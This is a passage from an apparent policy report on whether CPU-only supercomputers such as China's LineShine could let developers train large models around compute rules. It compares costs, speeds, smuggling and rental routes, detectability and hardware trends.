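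Published figures for LineShine's size conflict. TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) also gives the machine 40,960 processors with 304 cores each. That makes 12.45 million cores, so the figure in the title is probably missing a digit. TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores, which matches the 22,680 two-processor nodes described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study that simulated a brain on LineShine. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on such machines, infers 23,552 nodes from a diagram of the network. The training studies used 20,480 nodes, about nine-tenths of the 22,680 that match TOP500's count.

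LineShine kept first place on the November list, which TOP500 (2026) published on the 16th. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest since the project began in 1993. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware) explains that most new computing hardware now goes into AI data centres. Few of their owners enter them in the ranking, so LineShine's position is little guide to how it compares with the clusters that train frontier models.

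### The satellite-image model

The highest 16-bit training speed reported for LineShine comes from the Earth observation study by Zhang and colleagues. Their model, a transformer with 6.3 billion parameters, reconstructs satellite images from versions compressed by a factor of thousands. It starts from noise and gradually turns it into an image, using the compressed data as a guide.

On 20,480 nodes, training ran at 1.54 exaFLOP/s, or 15.7 per cent of the processors' 16-bit peak. The network calculations alone ran at 2.16 exaFLOP/s, so communication and reading data took more than a quarter of the time. In the mixed-precision test, by contrast, LineShine reached about 73 per cent of the whole machine's 16-bit peak. The processors can evidently multiply very large matrices efficiently, but training also involves smaller matrices and a lot of data movement.

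Much of the speed came from software written for this machine, as with the image generator in the *DiT-HC* experiments. With the processor's standard mathematics library, one training step on a single node took 51 seconds. Better use of the HBM halved that, and new code for matrix and vector operations brought it down to under 8 seconds. Improvements in communication and scheduling reduced it to 5.

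Zhang and colleagues ran only 20 steps and averaged the speed over the last ten. Each step covered 252 million tokens (here, pieces of images), which by the rule of thumb takes about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or six seconds at the reported speed. The figure of 1.54 exaFLOP/s is therefore an average over about one minute.

Zhang and colleagues also used the full machine to continue training a partly trained model. In 50 steps, the model reached a level of error that a run on four nodes had not reached after more than 5,000. Each step on the full machine covers far more data, so comparing step counts overstates its advantage. If each node had the same amount of work in both runs, the 50 large steps covered about 50 times as much data as 5,000 small ones. They would have taken about five minutes and used roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one two-thousandth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

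The study was an entry for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, and two of its authors work at the centre that runs LineShine. The reported speed is plausible because the step times on one node and on the full machine agree, but nobody outside the project appears to have reproduced it.

### How long larger runs would take

At 1.54 exaFLOP/s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take

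10²⁴ ÷ (1.54 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 650,000 seconds, or 7.5 days.

The table extends this to larger runs and adds the electricity LineShine would use if it drew as much power as it does when running Linpack. The last column is for Eagle, a Microsoft machine with 14,400 H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute | Time on LineShine | Electricity on LineShine | Time on Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.5 days | 7.6 GWh | 2 days |
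| 10²⁵ FLOP | 75 days | 76 GWh | 20 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 2 years | 760 GWh | 200 days |

On these figures, a training run on LineShine could pass the EU's threshold in two and a half months without any GPUs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take so long that the developer would probably do better to wait for newer hardware.

Eagle ranked seventh on the June list and has a quarter of LineShine's Linpack speed, but it would train a model 3.7 times as fast. LineShine would train a model about as fast as 3,900 H100s. A cluster of 3,900 H100s is large for a university, but the largest AI companies use clusters many times that size.

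All these times are based on the satellite-image model's speed, and a language model would probably run more slowly. The image model was trained with a batch of 252 million tokens, or about 12,300 tokens per node at each step. In the large language-model runs that Zhang and colleagues list for comparison, batches range from 4 million to about 20 million tokens. With a batch of 16 million, each LineShine node would get fewer than 800 tokens, and its matrices would be much smaller.

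The atomic-model study by Zhou and colleagues gives an idea of how much that could slow training. With the batch size unchanged, training on eight times as many LineShine nodes was only about four times as fast. If a smaller batch halved a language model's training speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 150 days.

A larger model would also need more communication between nodes. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model of 70 billion parameters needs about 1.1 terabytes, and a LineShine node has less than 0.6. The developer would have to spread each copy of the model over at least two nodes, and in practice more, because the intermediate results also take up memory. Even for their 6.3-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues group nodes in fours and divide among them some of the running averages that guide each adjustment of the weights.

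Long runs also have to survive hardware failures. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. LineShine has more than twice as many processors, and no published training run on it has lasted nearly that long. The Linpack run shows that the whole machine can work for several hours, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take months.

Better software could shorten these times. If training reached 40 per cent of peak on the same nodes, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a month. The tenfold improvement on a single node suggests further gains may be possible, although no large CPU run has come near 40 per cent at 16 bits.

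### Whether anyone has trained a language model on LineShine

There is no public record of anyone training a large language model on LineShine. Huanqiu's *刷新世界算力新高度 “灵晟”问鼎全球超算TOP500* (2026) lists LineShine's uses as weather and ocean research, engineering, materials, drug discovery, brain science, AI for science, and running large models. According to Sun Yat-sen University (2026), Lu Yutong, who directs the centre, also mentioned running AI models alongside scientific computing and simulation when she presented the design in June. In November, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) described mainly simulations in physics and materials science.

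The centre presents LineShine as a machine for both simulation and AI, so it would have had good reason to publicise a language model. But its silence isn't conclusive, because the centre doesn't announce everything promptly. TOP500 gives the year of installation as 2025, yet the machine did not appear on the list until June 2026.

LineShine's hardware does not rule out training a language model. The satellite-image model is a transformer, and most of its arithmetic is the same dense matrix multiplication that language models use. But a Chinese developer with access to accelerators would have little reason to choose LineShine.

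### One model on LineShine and on an accelerator machine

Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on LineShine and on another large Chinese supercomputer, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). CNIS has 45,056 accelerators similar to data-centre GPUs. Each peaks at 470 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly under half the speed of an H100.

Zhou and colleagues' model predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, so that chemists can simulate materials without a full quantum calculation. Because the force on an atom depends on how the energy changes as the atom moves, training on forces requires an extra round of differentiation. They say the model needs 32-bit numbers to stay accurate enough.

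The table gives the results for the largest version, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.9 billion of its 11.5 billion parameters at a time.

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 40,960 CPUs | 45,056 accelerators |
| 32-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Speed during training (exaFLOP/s) | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Share of peak | 24.4% | 35.5% |
| Speed including start-up (exaFLOP/s) | 1.03 | 0.76 |

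LineShine was faster overall, and each CPU did about a quarter more work than each accelerator. The accelerators reached a larger share of their peak speed, but the CPUs' peak was almost twice as high at 32-bit precision.

Start-up time seems to have hurt CNIS more, but its run was also shorter. Both runs had 1,000 steps, and LineShine's steps took about nine seconds instead of three because its batch was nearly four times as large. LineShine took longer to start (about 24 minutes, compared with 18), but this was a smaller share of its run. The larger batch may also have made each operation less useful. Zhou and colleagues found that raising the batch from 512 to 4,096 groups of atoms increased the final error in energy by less than 10 per cent, but LineShine's batch was about 15,000.

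Zhou and colleagues fully trained only the smallest version of their model, which has 1.09 billion parameters. It matched or approached the best existing models on many tests of materials and molecules. They ran speed tests on the 11.5-billion-parameter version but did not finish training it.

The CPUs also needed more tuning to achieve these results. At one-eighth of full scale, the team's improvements made the largest model five times faster on LineShine and 2.9 times faster on CNIS.

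The ranking would reverse for a language model, because developers can train it with 16-bit numbers. Going from 32 bits to 16 doubles the peak speed of an LX2 but multiplies that of a CNIS accelerator by about seven. If each machine reached the same share of its peak as it did in the atomic study, CNIS would train about three times as fast as LineShine. The gap might be smaller, because the accelerators' memory would have trouble supplying data fast enough. Each accelerator has a memory bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, less than half that of an LX2.

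## Whether the extra cost deters

CPUs can train large models, but at several times the normal cost. Whether that deters a developer depends on what the model is worth, how likely the developer is to be caught, and how much it would cost to get round the rule in other ways.

### The developer's choice

Suppose a rule stops a developer from using AI chips for a run that would cost C on them. Training on CPUs makes sense only if

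k × C + p × F < V, and also k × C + p × F < R.

The chance of getting caught is p, and F is what the developer would then lose in fines, confiscated machines and lost business. V is the model's value to the developer. R is the cost of the cheapest other route, including the risk of getting caught using it.

At the prices used earlier, $10 million buys a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP on AI chips. The same run costs $40 million on CPUs when k is 4, $100 million when k is 10 and $1 billion when k is 100. A 25 per cent chance of losing $100 million would add $25 million to each figure. The table leaves out that risk and shows whether CPUs are the best choice for a developer whose model is worth $200 million.

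| Cheapest other route | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented AI chips, $10 million | no | no | no |
| Smuggled chips at twice the normal price, $20 million | no | no | no |
| Smuggled chips at 5.5 times the normal price, $55 million | yes | no | no |
| None | yes | yes | no |

When k is 4, CPUs become the best choice if the cost of smuggled chips rises from $20 million to $55 million, even though the cost of using CPUs stays the same. Nobody would use CPUs when k is 100, whatever the other routes cost, because they would be paying $1 billion for a model worth $200 million.

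### What the other routes cost

Most of the evidence on the other routes comes from Chinese companies under US export controls. Those controls restrict who may have the chips and don't forbid any kind of training, but the companies face much the same choice.

Renting was the easiest route. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They could do this at close to the normal price, so R was about equal to C and CPUs could not compete.

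Renting chips overseas has become harder for Chinese companies. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that by early November Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips. The US rule on remote access followed within days, and The Vanguard USA reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Rentals below the rule's limit, which is equivalent to about 750 H100s, remain legal. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

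Smuggling has supplied far more computing power than any CPU machine. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. LineShine trains about as fast as 3,900 H100s, so the central estimate equals about 170 LineShines.

The price of smuggled chips has risen sharply. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported that a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025, perhaps a fifth more than in the US. By April 2026 it cost 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, compared with $550,000 in the US. Their sources attributed the rise to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling, including the March prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell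 B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported that sellers were asking $3 million to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the US price.

Buyers may pay less than the asking prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays figures from the South China Morning Post, also gives $3 million but compares it with US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, so the Chinese price is only 2.5 to 4 times the US price. Renting a smuggled server can be much cheaper than buying one. The highest April rent that Pan and colleagues reported was 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.80 an hour for each B300. Buying a server for $3 million and using it for three years would cost about $14 an hour for each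 chip.

Even at $3 million a server, smuggled B300s would be cheaper than CPUs. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 at 16 bits, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would need about 1,430 of them. Counting three months of the hardware's three-year life, as before, the run would cost about $44 million on B300s, compared with about $71 million on Xeon 6980Ps and $440 million on EPYCs. A smuggled server would have to cost about $4.8 million for the B300 run to cost as much as the Xeon run. The Xeon may also need an export licence, so a Chinese buyer might have to smuggle it too.

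Chinese companies have also bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, showed that Tencent trained its language model Hunyuan-Large on the H20. They put the H20's performance at three-quarters of an H100's, but its peak speed at 16 bits is only about 15 per cent of the H100's. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, some four times the price of an H100 in 2025. Many buyers wanted the H20 for inference, where its fast memory makes it better value. Still, Tencent accepted much slower arithmetic in order to train on a GPU.

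Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has made export controls based on hardware thresholds futile. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a weak GPU can replace a strong one. It doesn't extend to CPUs, because the H20 is itself a GPU and Tencent could run the usual GPU software on it with little change.

China itself now restricts the supply of weaker chips. According to 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, Chinese authorities stopped deliveries of 600,000 H200s in November, and the chips piled up in Hong Kong warehouses. The government wants companies to buy domestic AI chips instead.

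Those chips are the most plausible long-term substitute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s but less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will make. It estimates that a B300 gives 3.4 times as much performance per dollar as Huawei's newest chip. That estimate assumes a price of $20,000 and measures performance with 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for inference, so the hardware gap may be smaller for training. Huawei's less mature software probably widens it.

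Gaming GPUs are cheap for the arithmetic they do. An RTX 4090 can perform about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second with the precision that training needs, and it cost $1,600 at launch. That is about $10 per trillion operations per second, compared with $16 for a B200 and $48 for a Xeon 6980P. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's driver blocks direct data exchange between cards, although Gupta and colleagues note that a start-up released a modified driver in 2024 that removed this block. Gaming cards therefore suit small models well, but in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, communication between cards would cancel much of the saving.

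When AI chips became scarce in 2026, buyers in China looked for older and smaller GPUs. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times) reports that the price of servers with the A100, a GPU from 2020, tripled to as much as 600,000 yuan. Traders also sold gaming GPUs modified for inference. The article doesn't mention a similar surge in demand for CPUs.

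The table compares the routes, with Nvidia's newest chips at US prices set to 1. The figures are rough, and those for the H20 and Ascend are based only on peak arithmetic speed.

| Route | Relative cost of training | Scale reached | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | about 1 | the most advanced Alibaba and ByteDance models | needs a licence above about 750 H100s |
| Smuggled AI chips | about 1.2 in late 2025, up to 6 in November 2026 | 660,000 H100-equivalents by end of 2025 | scarce |
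| Weaker legal chips (H20) | about 4 | 220,000 H100-equivalents | restricted by both governments |
| Domestic AI chips (Ascend) | about 3.4, plus losses from software | 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | limited by memory supply |
| Gaming GPUs | about 1 for small models, more for large ones | unknown | in demand for inference |
| CPUs with a matrix extension | about 8 | LineShine, about 3,900 H100s | no known use for large language models |

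CPUs are still the most expensive route, but the gap has shrunk since late 2025, when smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. It shrank because enforcement made the other routes more expensive, while CPUs hardly changed. The more governments succeed against smuggling and renting, the more deterrence depends on k. If a government closed every other route, a k of 8 would be the only remaining obstacle for a determined developer.

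### Four developers

For a hobbyist, k hardly matters. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters costs about $3 on a Xeon instead of 50 cents on an H100, a difference too small to deter anyone. Most hobbyists could not afford a large run on either kind of chip. A run of 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold, costs about $11,000 on H100s and $71,000 on Xeons, and a single Xeon would take eight years to finish it. Hobbyists who could afford such a run would buy gaming GPUs.

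A company gains nothing by training on CPUs if the rule counts FLOP on any processor, as the EU's does, because it would have the same duties and pay k times as much for the run. If the rule covers only AI chips, training on CPUs is legal and p × F is zero. But at k = 8, switching to CPUs would add $70 million to the cost of a $10 million run, far more than the reports and audits needed to comply are likely to cost.

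If, however, the authorities would not license the run at all, the extra cost deters the company only when the model is worth less than the cost of training it on CPUs, k × C. With k = 8, a valuable product could easily be worth more than that. If the model was worth $200 million, for example, the company would gain by spending $80 million on CPUs. It would have other reasons to hesitate, though. The Xeons and their servers would cost about $820 million to buy, and the regulator could extend the rule to CPUs before the run finished. A company with offices in several countries might find it easier to train in one without the rule.

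For a company that breaks the law in secret, the risk of getting caught can matter as much as the price. Epoch AI's model assumes that about 25 per cent of smuggled computing power is detected, though its range is very wide and the figure is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that detection would cost the company $100 million. A run that costs $10 million at normal chip prices would then have an expected cost of $45 million on chips smuggled at twice the normal price, with $20 million for the run and $25 million for the risk of detection. At 5.5 times the normal price, the total is $80 million, the same as a run on CPUs at k = 8 that is never detected.

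On paper, the two routes cost about the same in November 2026. In practice, the CPU route would require tens of thousands of CPUs with matrix extensions, as well as engineers to rewrite the company's software. A buyer in China also faces less risk, because selling the restricted chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI. Without the $25 million for risk, smuggled chips are again clearly cheaper.

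The extra cost matters less to a state under embargo, which does not face its own fines and may value a model far above its commercial price. Such a state is limited by the number of good chips it can make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A factory that makes advanced CPUs can generally make AI chips too, and a wafer used for CPUs yields less training than one used for AI chips. So k still matters to such a state, because making CPUs instead of AI chips reduces the amount of training it can do.

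Training on CPUs could make sense if AI chips depended on a part that CPUs can do without. HBM is the obvious candidate, because Epoch AI identifies it as the main limit on Huawei's production. But replacing the HBM on an AI chip is easier than training on CPUs. About half the Ascend chips Huawei plans to make in 2026 are a version that seems to use slower, more plentiful memory of the kind found in phones and laptops. The LX2, the CPU in LineShine, also uses HBM.

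### Cost and visibility

A higher k also makes a run harder to hide, because most of the extra money goes on extra machines. These figures use the same assumptions as before and are for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

| Chip | Number of chips | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,430 | 2 |
| H100 | 3,250 | 3.4 |
| Xeon 6980P | 32,700 | 25 |
| EPYC 9755 | 195,000 | 150 |

Moving from B200s to Xeons multiplies the number of chips by 23 and the power by about 11. More people would also have to know about the project, including suppliers, builders, technicians to replace failed parts and programmers to adapt the software, and any of them might reveal it.

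A patient developer could use a tenth as many Xeons, which would draw only 2.5 megawatts, but the run would take two and a half years. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed about every nine months, a rival who started when that run finished could match the model with about a tenth of the compute. Spreading the run over many small sites would also make it less conspicuous, but might cost about three times as much.

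The link between cost and visibility is weaker than the table suggests, because a building full of CPUs would not look unusual to inspectors. Cloud companies, banks and web hosts all run such buildings, and 25 megawatts is not much for a commercial data centre. A hall with 1,430 B200s is far smaller and so harder to spot, but it is easier to recognise as a training site, because few customers need B200s and the handful of suppliers keep records of their buyers.

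Existing warning signs also depend on features of AI chips. CSET notes that chip factories had to treat the combination of HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a sign that a customer might be evading the controls. Very few CPUs have HBM, so most would not have triggered this warning. Malaysia's planned disclosure of GPU imports would also miss a CPU data centre, though its disclosure of power use might reveal one.

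A company that already owned enough server CPUs would have no purchase to conceal. Its power bill might still reveal the training, since training keeps processors busy day and night for months, while website traffic rises and falls. But scientific simulation and video processing can produce the same steady load, so an inspector would need to see what the machines were running.

Smuggling also leaves traces in trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A similar mismatch for CPUs would be much harder to spot amid the normal trade in servers.

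### LineShine as a test of deterrence

LineShine is the closest example of someone accepting the CPU penalty because of a hardware rule. Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, calls it a direct answer to US export controls. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* says China accepts lower performance and higher power use in return for independence from foreign hardware and software.

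For the machine's main work, though, the penalty is small. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) presents LineShine as infrastructure for scientific and engineering computing, including AI. On 64-bit arithmetic, which most simulations need, it does about 85 per cent as much work per joule as El Capitan, which has GPU circuits. China would face the eightfold penalty only if it used LineShine to train language models.

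China has accelerators, so a complete lack of them does not explain why it built LineShine. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says the machine has no advanced AI chips, probably because the tools for making them are under export controls. But the Chinese supercomputer CNIS has 45,056 accelerators, and Huawei is making hundreds of thousands of Ascends. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. LineShine would add about 0.2 per cent to that. If the government regarded CPUs as its way round the embargo, it would presumably have built more machines like LineShine.

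LineShine exposes a weakness in using k to predict behaviour. The penalty factor includes each run's share of the hardware cost, but the centre in Shenzhen has already bought the hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 75 days and use 76 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $6 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than the $9 million the run would cost on B200s with the hardware included. The centre would also have to give up 75 days of simulations, whose value is hard to put in dollars. The extra cost may hardly deter the owner of a large CPU machine with time to spare.

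LineShine also offers some evidence of how visible such machines are. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) calls it "previously unlisted", although it dates from 2025. Entry to the list is voluntary, and LineShine appeared because its owners submitted their results. Addison Snell, who runs a research firm that follows supercomputers, told Reuters that the machine's rank did not surprise him but that China's wish for recognition did. The November list included no other big new system from China, but one could exist without having been submitted. Foreign governments may have known about LineShine long before the public did.

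### Known cases

No developer is publicly known to have trained a model on CPUs to avoid a rule. The team behind Fugaku-LLM used CPUs because GPUs were scarce, and no rule prevented it from using GPUs. A covert run would not be public, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems. Developers have also had little reason to try, because few rules restrict training itself and, until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy.

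CPUs may already be helping indirectly. CSET notes that a company which moves its inference to CPUs frees its AI chips for developing new models. This would cost far less than training on CPUs, which are at less of a disadvantage in inference. If a company has 10,000 H100s and uses 6,000 of them to serve customers, moving a third of that work to CPUs would increase the number available for training from 4,000 to 6,000. Regulators enforcing a control on AI chips would count 10,000 both before and after the move.

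The third premise has therefore held so far, but largely because cheaper options were available. The extra cost of CPUs is enough to deter hobbyists and companies whose models are worth only a few times what they cost to train from attempting large runs. It would not reliably deter a state, the owner of an idle CPU supercomputer, or a company with a very valuable model and no other way to train it.

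## How long CPUs will stay impractical

The fourth premise is that the cost gap lasts for as long as the rule has to work. The gap could mean the penalty factor k, which compares CPUs with the AI chips on sale at the same date. It could also mean how far CPUs are from affordably training a model of a fixed capability, such as one that costs $10 million to train on AI chips today. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so training that model on CPUs could become affordable even if k never changed.

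Which gap matters depends on the purpose of the rule. US export controls aim to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, so their success depends on k. An international ban on models above a certain level of ability would have to stop everyone from reaching that level, so its success depends on how fast that level gets cheaper to reach.

### How k changes over time

If CPUs and AI chips improve at the same rate, k stays the same. Otherwise,

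k after t years = k today × (AI chips' yearly gain ÷ CPUs' yearly gain)ᵗ,

where a yearly gain of 1.37 means that a dollar buys 37 per cent more training each year. For k to fall from 8 to 1 in ten years, the CPUs' yearly gain would have to be 1.23 times that of AI chips.

CPUs now improve slowly at running ordinary programs. Peake cites figures from Hennessy and Patterson showing that annual growth in the speed of a single sequence of instructions fell from 52 per cent in the 1980s to 3 per cent by 2018. CPU makers have added cores instead. Shrout writes in *Nvidia is challenging 20 years of datacenter CPU design* that the top Xeons of 2014 had 14 to 18 cores and that an AMD EPYC now has 128, while the speed of each core has about doubled.

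The whole EPYC chip is therefore about 14 times faster than the 18-core chip, a gain of 30 per cent a year over the ten years to its launch in 2024. But over the same period the price of a top server CPU rose from about $4,100 to $13,000, and its power from 145 to 500 watts. Performance per dollar thus grew by only about 16 per cent a year, and performance per watt by about 15 per cent.

CPUs with matrix extensions have improved faster at the arithmetic used in training. The table compares the Xeon 8480+, the first top-end Xeon with AMX, to the Xeon 6980P, and the H100 to the B200. The chips in each pair came out about two years apart.

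| Chip | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar (billion) | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per watt (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 33 | 1,410 |
| Nvidia B200 | 64 | 2,250 |
| Gain | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Intel Xeon 8480+ | 11 | 330 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 21 | 520 |
| Gain | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

The H100 figure assumes a price of $30,000, roughly what it cost when new, instead of the lower 2025 price used earlier. On these figures, k hardly changed between the two generations. But two chips of each kind are too few to establish a trend, and much of the Xeon's gain per dollar comes from Intel's price cut in 2025. At the 6980P's launch price, the gain would be 1.4 times.

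The biggest improvement in CPUs was adding the matrix extension. The Xeon 6980P has six times the EPYC's peak 16-bit speed for about the same price and power, a gain equal to twelve years of improvement at 16 per cent a year. Intel can't repeat that step, although it could make the matrix units larger. AMD hasn't taken it yet, and may gain much less if it chooses the compact design that the ACE standard allows.

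AI chips have kept improving too. *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* (Dongarra, 2026) gives Nvidia's peak 16-bit speeds as 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 2022 generation, 2,250 trillion for 2024 and 4,000 trillion for Rubin in 2026. That is a gain of about 42 per cent a year per chip, though higher prices and power use offset some of it.

### The case for convergence

Some supercomputing specialists think CPUs with matrix units could make separate accelerators unnecessary. LineShine is their main example. In his June report on the machine, Dongarra describes building matrix circuits into the CPU as a new strategic direction for supercomputing. He thinks it is particularly useful in research that mixes simulation with AI, where programs constantly switch between the two.

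This case is strongest for 64-bit arithmetic, where the efficiency of CPU-only machines has improved much faster than that of machines with GPUs. On Linpack, Japan's Fugaku, from 2020, performs 14.8 billion operations per joule, according to Dongarra's slides. LineShine, installed five years later, performs 52.1 billion, a gain of 29 per cent a year. Among machines with GPU circuits, Frontier, from 2022, performs 55 billion and Italy's new HPC7 performs 65.7 billion, about a fifth more. Aurora, an American machine with Intel GPUs, performs 26.1 billion, half as many as LineShine.

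Nvidia has contributed to this by prioritising AI. Its chips' peak 64-bit speed fell from 67 trillion FLOP/s in 2022 to 40 trillion in 2024 and 33 trillion in Rubin, its newest GPU. Each of LineShine's LX2 CPUs peaks at about 60 trillion, so a scientist choosing hardware by 64-bit speed might reasonably prefer the LX2 to Rubin.

LineShine's software is also improving. Dongarra reports that new routines for attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, run on average 13.6 times faster than the best previous ones. Some types of calculation now achieve more than 40 per cent of the matrix units' peak. These figures are for individual routines, and the fastest published training run on LineShine achieved 15.7 per cent. But the improvements suggest that k for such a CPU could still fall.

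General-purpose chips have replaced specialised ones before. When the TOP500 ranking began in 1993, most of the machines on it had specialised designs, mainly for vector arithmetic. Cheap mass-market microprocessors then replaced them, and 92 per cent of the ranked machines now use x86 processors. CPU makers also added vector instructions to their own chips, much as they are now adding matrix instructions.

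At the lower precision used in AI, however, the gap between CPUs and GPUs shows little sign of closing. LineShine runs 3.6 times faster on the mixed-precision test than on Linpack, while CHIE-4, a Japanese system with Nvidia B200s, runs 24.4 times faster. So CHIE-4 has more than two-fifths of LineShine's mixed-precision speed, though only a sixteenth of its Linpack speed. The H100's 16-bit peak is about four times the LX2's, and Rubin's is about 17 times the LX2's. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* also concludes that machines with GPUs still train AI models much faster for the same power.

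Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, a report on a supercomputing conference, suggests a reason for this. In a GPU, many threads work together on one matrix multiplication. With Arm's matrix extension, which the LX2 uses, each thread fills its own tile. Lockwood thinks Arm's design handles small or oddly shaped matrices better but probably uses more energy per operation on the large matrices of a transformer. He also regards LineShine as a machine for simulation rather than AI, and doubts that the LX2 will appear in other systems because of unusual features such as a network connection built into the package.

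Convergence may not last even in scientific computing. AMD's forthcoming MI430X will peak at 288 trillion 64-bit operations per second, nearly five times as many as an LX2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive*. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Nvidia plans a version of Rubin for scientific simulation in 2028. Scientists can also reach 64-bit accuracy with low-precision circuits by solving a problem roughly and then correcting the answer. Dongarra reports that this makes a B200 more than eight times faster at solving dense sets of equations. Most simulations, however, use sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for these. LineShine leads the ranking for such work, although it reaches less than 1 per cent of its peak speed when doing it.

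Market incentives may be the best reason to doubt that k will fall much. The microprocessors that replaced vector machines were sold to a mass market, but AI chips now have the demand that pays for rapid development. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon write in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (2026) that generative AI has shifted the centre of advanced computing towards large AI platforms and is reshaping the hardware that science depends on. Satoshi Matsuoka, whose group was sceptical of matrix units in general-purpose processors, told The Next Platform that these units were useful for training. A company that trains models all day therefore has good reason to buy chips with as many of them as possible. CPU makers must also satisfy customers who don't multiply large matrices, such as a bank that runs databases, and those customers would be paying for circuits they don't use.

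If the performance per dollar of AI chips keeps improving by 37 per cent a year and that of CPUs by only 16 per cent, a k of 8 will rise to about 18 in five years. If CPUs with matrix extensions improve as fast as AI chips, k will stay at 8. The fourth premise therefore looks fairly secure for a rule meant to keep developers behind the frontier.

### When CPUs reach a fixed capability

Suppose a model costs C to train on AI chips today, and therefore k × C on CPUs. Each year, a dollar buys h times as much arithmetic on CPUs, and better software divides the arithmetic needed for a model of the same ability by s. After t years, training such a model on CPUs costs

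k × C ÷ (h × s)ᵗ.

This equals C when (h × s)ᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k ÷ ln(h × s).

For example, if h is 1.37 and s is 3, the cost of training on CPUs falls by a factor of 4.11 a year. If k is 10, that cost will match today's cost of training on AI chips in 2.30 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.6 years. The table also gives the times for much slower progress, which a strict international agreement might cause.

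| k | Years if h = 1.37 and s = 3 | Years if h = 1.06 and s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 14.9 |

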